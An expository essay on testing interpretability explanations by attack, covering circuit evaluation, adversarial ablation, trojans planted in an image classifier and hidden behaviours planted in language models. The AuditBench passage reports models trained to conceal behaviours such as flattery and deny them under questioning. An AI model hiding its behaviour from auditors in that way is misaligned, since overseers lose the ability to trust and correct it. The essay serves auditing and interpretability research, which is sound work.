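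### Searching for inputs on which the circuit fails

An attacker can also target the explanation itself by looking for an input on which the explanation and the network disagree, even if the network is right. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this with three published circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*: the circuit of Wang and colleagues for choosing the right name, GPT-2's circuit for completing a range of years, and a small model's circuit for predicting which parameter comes next in the written description of a Python function.

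They ran each circuit on 1,000 prompts and replaced the signals from outside it with signals from another prompt of the same kind. With 1,000 replacement prompts, this gave a million pairs. For each pair they compared the model's probabilities p with the circuit's probabilities q:

divergence = sum over all possible next tokens of p × ln(p / q)

The divergence is 0 when the model and the circuit agree completely. If the model is certain of one token, a divergence of 5 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 0.7%.

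For the name circuit, the average divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. The figures were 3.91 and 12.07 for the Python circuit, and 2.09 and 5.31 for the circuit that completes years. The worst case for the name circuit was a harmless sentence in which Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives away a basketball. The model's top prediction was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them".

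Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the name circuit often failed when the gift was a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. They report other evidence too, but the ten worst pairs are weak evidence for this on their own, because the six that involve a kiss or a necklace come from only three sentences and the other four all involve a basketball.

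The replacement signals may also cause some of the failures. Five of the ten worst pairs for the name circuit shared one replacement sentence, and seven of the ten worst for the Python circuit shared one. Geng and colleagues later showed how such replacements can distort a circuit's behaviour. When the replacement sentences had the same place and object as the original, the name circuit did better on average, but its worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. A mismatch of place or object therefore can't explain all the failures.

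The divergence can be large even when the circuit and the model have the same first choice, as they did in the ten worst cases for the circuit that completes years. Most of these cases began with a year such as 1694, which leaves few possible endings, and took their replacement signals from a year such as 1601, which leaves many.

The search tried random pairs and did not adjust them to increase the disagreement, so a search that did might find larger failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 independent samples are enough to set, with 95% confidence, a limit that the divergence stays below in 99% of cases. This does not restrict how large the divergence can be in the remaining 1%, and an attacker needs only one bad case.

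### Removing the parts that should not matter

An adversary can keep the input fixed and choose which parts of the network to remove, instead of searching for difficult inputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses such an adversary in a method for explaining a language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. About 10,000 pieces are in use across many texts, but on average only about 205 matter at any one position in a text.

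A second network predicts how important each piece is at each position, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a piece has importance g, the adversary can choose a number r between 0 and 1 to decide how much of it to keep:

amount kept = g + (1 − g) × r

The adversary cannot remove any of a piece with importance 1, but it can remove any amount of a piece with importance 0, because such a piece should not affect the output. It adjusts the amounts it removes step by step to make the output differ as much as possible from the original model's. During training, the method learns pieces and importances that withstand these removals.

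Removing all the supposedly unused pieces together would be a much weaker test than letting an adversary choose which ones to remove. If one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look unused. An adversary can remove just one, and the change in the score shows that the piece was used.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which someone invents a separate piece for every text in the training data. Each piece reproduces the model's output for its own text and has importance 0 on every other text. Together the pieces match the model perfectly on the training data, but they are only a lookup table and don't explain how the model works. Leaving some of them in on texts where they don't belong would disrupt the output, so an adversary that can choose any combination of pieces would show that the explanation is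 wrong.

Their own explanation only partly passes this test. After the adversary had made 20 steps of adjustment, the average divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unused pieces therefore changes the output drastically.

A successful attack does not prove that the explanation is wrong, because an adversary without limits would also reject some sound explanations. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a model that holds more circuits than it has neurons. Only a few circuits do useful work on any input, and each of the others adds a little random noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 idle circuits each add or subtract 0.01 from a word's score. Their effects mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.3. If the right word leads by 3, the noise doesn't change the answer, and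 it seems fair to call the idle circuits unused. But an adversary that removes every idle circuit that lowers a wrong word's score, and keeps the 500 or so that raise it, can add about 5 to that score, which changes the answer.

To make this harder, the researchers require the adversary to use the same choices for every text in a batch. Noise that helps the wrong word in one text will usually have a different effect in another, whereas a real flaw in the explanation should cause problems in many texts. The figures above already include this restriction, so the collapse at 160 steps is difficult to dismiss as noise tuned to a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues say that their explanation is less robust than they would like.

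Bushnaq and colleagues don't have a fully satisfying answer to how robust an explanation should be. They suggest starting from the changes that people might actually want to make to a model. For instance, someone might remove the pieces that matter for biology to make a model forget the subject. The explanation would be robust enough if this removal didn't change the model's other answers, even if a long search could find some strange combination of pieces whose removal would. They acknowledge that an explanation with such exceptions is only mostly faithful, but consider that acceptable because the description is much shorter.

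This standard suits someone who wants to edit a model, but it is less helpful for judging whether an attack confirms a mechanism. An attacker who controls only the input cannot remove pieces at will, so the adversary may create conditions that no text would produce. But an unusual text might make many small contributions line up in the same direction, and few people would consider such texts when deciding which changes matter in practice. One could check for this by searching for texts on which the important pieces alone give a different answer from the whole model. Any failure found would come from an input that an attacker could use.

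## What attacks show when the mechanism is known, and what a failed attack shows

In nearly all the experiments so far, nobody knew for certain how the network worked or could check whether a successful attack had supported a true explanation or a false one. Medical researchers avoid this problem by first trying a new blood test on people known to have the disease and people known not to have it. Testing explanations by attack requires similar calibration, on networks whose flaw or algorithm researchers already know.

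The calibration would measure both parts of the likelihood ratio. Researchers would derive attacks from many explanations they know to be right and many that are plausible but wrong, then count how many attacks succeed in each group. Experiments with planted flaws have provided some data on attacks from right explanations, but hardly any on attacks from wrong ones.

### Twelve planted trojans

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, an image classifier, to judge interpretability tools by a useful task, as Casper had urged. For each trojan, they picked a wrong label at random from ImageNet's thousand classes, then trained the network further on images that included a few altered ones.

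For the four patch trojans, the researchers pasted a small picture, such as a clownfish, into one in every 3,000 training images and changed those images' labels. They blurred the edges of the patch so that the network could not learn to react to sharp edges alone. For the four style trojans, they redrew images in a different style, such as elephant skin. For the four natural-feature trojans, they relabelled some training images that already contained a particular feature. For example, they changed the label of some images containing a fork to "cicada".

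Half of the patch and style trojans each worked on only one class. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan, but the star was meant to have no effect on images of other things. To train the network to make this distinction, the researchers paired each altered wallet image with an image of something else that also had the star but kept its own label.

| Type of trojan | Example | How often the trigger works |
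|---|---|---|
| Patch | clownfish gives "albatross" | 92–98% |
| Style | elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

The last column shows the success rate of attacks built from correct explanations. It is surprisingly low for natural features. An attack built from an exact understanding of what a fork does to this network would still fail about seven times in ten.

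Casper and colleagues then compared nine methods that produce pictures meant to resemble a trigger. Some, including the method behind the bee patches and a new variant of it, search for patches that cause the wrong label. Others generate pictures that strongly activate a neuron, and one is the automated copy/paste attack. For each method, 100 people saw its ten best pictures for each trojan and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods. The table averages the published results by type of trojan, and leaves out the four weakest methods apart from one that studies inner neurons.

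| Source of the pictures | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method behind the bee patches | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| New variant of it | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Automated copy/paste | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Activating the wrong label's output neuron | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Activating inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
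| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

No method reached 50% on average. Combining the methods gave the best result, but the two-point gain over the best single method was not statistically significant. Inner neurons were a worse guide than the output neuron, perhaps because the network recognises a trigger through many neurons at once.

Results varied widely between triggers, which the averages don't show. With the new variant, all 100 people identified the sandwich trigger but only one identified the fork. About 12 would have picked the fork by guessing, so the pictures must have looked more like something else on the list. A method that suggests the right explanation for one flaw can therefore suggest a convincing but wrong one for another.

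Casper and colleagues warn that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, which may make trojans easier to find than natural flaws. People looking for natural flaws also have no list of eight options to choose from. For calibration, though, the main gap is that nobody built attacks from the wrong answers. Researchers could paste in the objects that people mistook for the fork and count how often the network outputs "cicada". This would measure how often a believable wrong explanation leads to a successful attack.

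### Wrong guesses that might still work

A competition in 2024 used the same network. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that a team led by Jieun Yun beat the benchmark's previous record of 49%, though style trojans remained hard to find. A second challenge was to find four secret natural-feature triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries, from Yun's team and Angus Nicolson, found all four.

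Both of these entries compared the network with a version that had no trojans. Nicolson's method turns a word into a direction in the network's activations and measures how much a small step in that direction raises the score of a label. It then ranks words by the difference in this increase between the two networks. Someone investigating a natural flaw usually has no copy of the network without the flaw to compare it with.

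For the trojan that produces "punching bag", one entry wrongly guessed boxing gloves, and for the one that produces "drum", two entries wrongly guessed a barrel and a basket. Attacks based on these guesses might well succeed, because boxing gloves often appear with punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. The attack would then have found something else the network had learned, even though the guess about the trojan was wrong. So a calibration can't treat every answer except the planted one as false. Repeating the attack on the clean network would help identify these cases, because an attack that uses an association learned before the trojan was planted should work on both networks.

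### Planted behaviours in language models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

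Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed the target's activations did worse. They helped on some models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, but made little difference on models that had learned it from example conversations.

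Calibration depends on how researchers plant the flaw. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They planted each habit in small models by seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the variants showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still found the habit much more easily in some variants than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise.

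In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) also studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only one of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

They collected many such cases and asked another AI model to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations had helped uncover planted behaviours in earlier studies, but none improved these predictions. A planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which makes it easy to notice. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, and the tools rarely identified it as the cause. Success rates on planted flaws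 therefore probably overstate how often these tools lead to correct explanations of natural ones.

Planted triggers also can't confirm claims about a network's internal workings. Casper and colleagues know that a fork triggers "cicada" because they relabelled the pictures, but training set the weights that connect the two. If a researcher names both the fork and the neuron that carries its effect, the benchmark can confirm only the fork. Testing claims about circuits requires networks whose algorithm is known. Researchers can write the algorithm first and turn it into a network's weights with Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023. They can also train a small network on a task simple enough for them to work out almost everything the network does.

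### Sums that a small network gets wrong

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer language model to add two five-digit numbers. People add from right to left, so they know about each carry before they need it. This network has to write the leftmost digit first, so it must compute whether a carry will reach that digit before it writes the others.

According to Quirke and Barez, the network works out each digit separately:

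1. It adds the two digits in that column and keeps only the last digit of the result.
2. It adds 1 if the next column to the right sums to 10 or more.
3. It also adds 1 if that next column sums to exactly 9 and the column after it sums to 10 or more.

Each of the network's three attention heads supplies the information from one of the three columns. When the researchers neutralised the head for the digit's own column, the error measure on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Neutralising either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. The researchers think a later part of the network has memorised how to combine the three results, but they did not test this.

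These steps use no digits from more than two columns to the right, so a carry gets lost if it has to pass through two columns that each sum to 9. The network should get 45 + 55 right and 445 + 555 wrong, and Quirke and Barez found that it was reliable on the first kind of sum but not the second. They say that their analysis predicted this failure, but their training records also showed large errors on these sums. It is unclear which came first, so the explanation may have been partly fitted to errors they had already seen.

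Even so, the prediction is much more specific than those behind most image attacks. The bee hypothesis gave no reason to expect the traffic light to work on one photograph and fail on another. The addition algorithm predicts the network's answer to each of the 10 billion possible sums, including the exact wrong answers. It also predicts which similar sums should come out right, and these can serve as controls. For example, 445 + 554 should come out right, though it differs from 445 + 555 by only one digit.

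This precision exposes a problem that a simple count of failures would miss. In a follow-up, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, describe the one-layer network as using only the first two steps, so that it looks just one column to the right. The two descriptions imply different answers:

| Sum | Correct answer | If it looks two columns to the right | If it looks one column to the right |
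|---|---|---|---|
| 445 + 554 | 0999 | 0999 | 0999 |
| 045 + 055 | 0100 | 0100 | 0000 |
| 555 + 446 | 1001 | 0001 | 0901 |
| Share of random five-digit sums it gets wrong | – | about 1.4% | about 17% |

The follow-up reports that the network answers 555 + 446 with 0901, which fits the one-column description. But it also reports 99% accuracy, which fits the two-column description much better if the test sums were random. The finding that the network gets sums like 45 + 55 right also fits the two-column description much better. Neither description fits all the reported results. The network may look two columns ahead only some of the time, or 0901 may have come from a retrained copy. A list of the network's wrong answers would probably settle this. Checking only whether the network fails on 555 + 446 would not have distinguished the two descriptions, because both predict that it fails.

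The failures also give little evidence about which heads perform the computation, because any network that used inputs from no more than two columns to the right would make the same mistakes. Quirke and Barez trained a second network from a different random start, and it had the same weakness.

The results of attempted repairs also fit the idea that one layer is not enough to pass a carry along. Quirke and colleagues found that neither adding difficult sums to the training data nor adding heads solved the problem in a one-layer network. With at least two layers and plenty of difficult sums in training, most networks learned to handle long carries, and 29 of the 46 they trained made fewer than ten mistakes in a million sums.

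If a network always adds correctly, even a perfect explanation of it won't predict an input on which it fails, which leaves little room to test the explanation with an attack. Quirke and colleagues therefore tested their explanation of these networks by changing activations instead. When they changed only the information about a carry, the digit that depended on it changed and no others did. Comparable changes that left the carry alone had no such effect.

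### How much a failure counts

An attack can also fail on a network that does have the flaw. In the fingers example, the attack has a 90% chance of success if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so one failure lowers the researcher's belief in the hypothesis from 0.30 to about 0.04. The drop is large only because the hypothesis made success so likely.

The trojans show what happens when attacks built from a correct explanation succeed less often. The table uses the same starting belief of 0.30. It assumes that an attack built from a wrong explanation would produce the named label once in a thousand attempts, and that the photographs are independent.

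| Explanation | Success rate if right | Belief after one success | Belief after one failure | Belief after ten failures in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish patch gives "albatross" | 93.3% | over 0.99 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| Fork gives "cicada" | 30.8% | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Chair gives "coho salmon" | 17.6% | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

For the fork and the chair, a single successful attack is nearly conclusive, while a single failed attack means very little. Successes and failures should count equally only when their likelihood ratios are equally far from 1.

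When a failed attack is evidence against a claim, it is also evidence against stronger claims. If pasted fingers have no effect on the fish score, then no neuron carries that effect, including neuron A. A successful attack with fingers supports the claim that neuron A carries the effect no more than the same claim about neuron B. An attack can therefore refute a claim about a mechanism more easily than it can confirm one. If the one-layer network had reliably given the right answer to 445 + 555, the algorithm described in 2023 would have been wrong, regardless of what the heads were doing.

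### Backup heads

Redundancy can make an attack fail even when the explanation correctly describes what the network normally does. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

Wang and colleagues selected the eight heads with the most direct influence on the answer after the knockout and examined their behavior in the intact model. Four behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses. A researcher who knew only about the name movers would have predicted a much larger drop, and might have abandoned a largely correct account when it did not happen.

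Wang and colleagues suggest that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout can't be the only cause, because in 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in language models trained without it.

The accurate arithmetic networks have another kind of redundancy, in which several heads always do the same job. In one network that both adds and subtracts, three heads pass the final layer information about whether to borrow from the next column. Ablating heads one at a time had made each of the three look unimportant, and swapping any one head's output had almost no effect. Swapping all three outputs together changed the digit every time.

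Anyone whose prediction fails can always blame redundancy and say that something else in the network must have taken over. This explanation is credible only if it leads to a prediction of its own, for example that GPT-2 will fail when the name movers and their backups are both removed, but not when the same number of other heads are removed.

### The Duhem problem

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. A prediction also depends on other assumptions, such as that the instruments work, so when it fails, the physicist knows that the hypothesis or one of those assumptions is wrong, but not which.

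Astronomers met this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. He calculated where another one should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that position. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and this time the fault was in Newton's theory.

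An attack also depends on such assumptions. The researcher who pastes fingers onto a shoe assumes that the classifier can still detect them. Many classifiers shrink a picture before processing it, which may reduce the fingers to a pink smudge. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her pasting is too poor to have any effect. A failure then lowers her belief only from 0.30 to 0.19, instead of to 0.04, because the pasting may have caused the failure.

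She can avoid most of this doubt by first checking the picture in a way that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. For example, she could train a probe to detect hands from the classifier's activations on ordinary photographs, then see whether it detects the pasted ones. If it does and the attack still fails, she has less reason to blame the picture. Testing whether the pasted fingers raise the fish score on a plain background would not be enough, because they would also fail to raise it if the hypothesis were false.

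### Fixing the prediction in advance

Excuses for a failed attack are easier to judge fairly before the result is known. Medical researchers often register their hypotheses and methods before a trial for this reason, and someone who tests an explanation by attack can do the same on a smaller scale. She should write down the wrong answer and the effect size she expects, the number of attempts, the controls, and the checks that would excuse a failure.

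The size of the effect is the hardest to specify, because many explanations don't imply one. Karvonen and colleagues tested claims that a change to a prompt would alter how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. With 30 responses to each version of the prompt, they counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The gap is sensible, because with so few responses a difference of 15 points can easily arise by chance. But researchers who use such limits should also report how many results fell between them, or their results will look more decisive than they were.

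The natural-feature trojans are a rough guide to what to expect from the fish classifier. Their triggers, including those of the secret trojans, worked between 18% and 43% of the time, so fingers shouldn't be expected to work on every shoe. Suppose the researcher predicts a success rate of at least 20% and pastes hands onto 50 different shoes, with carrots on the same shoes as a control. She could decide beforehand to count six or more "fish" answers as a success, one or none as a failure, and anything in between as undecided, provided that the carrots produce "fish" no more than once.

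If the true rate is 20% and the photographs are independent, she would get five or fewer successes only about 5% of the time, and one or none only about once in 5,000 experiments. A failure by this rule would be strong evidence against her prediction, as long as the probe had detected the hands. If she then thought of a reason why the hands should have been larger, she could test it on 50 new shoes, but she would still have to report the results from the first 50.
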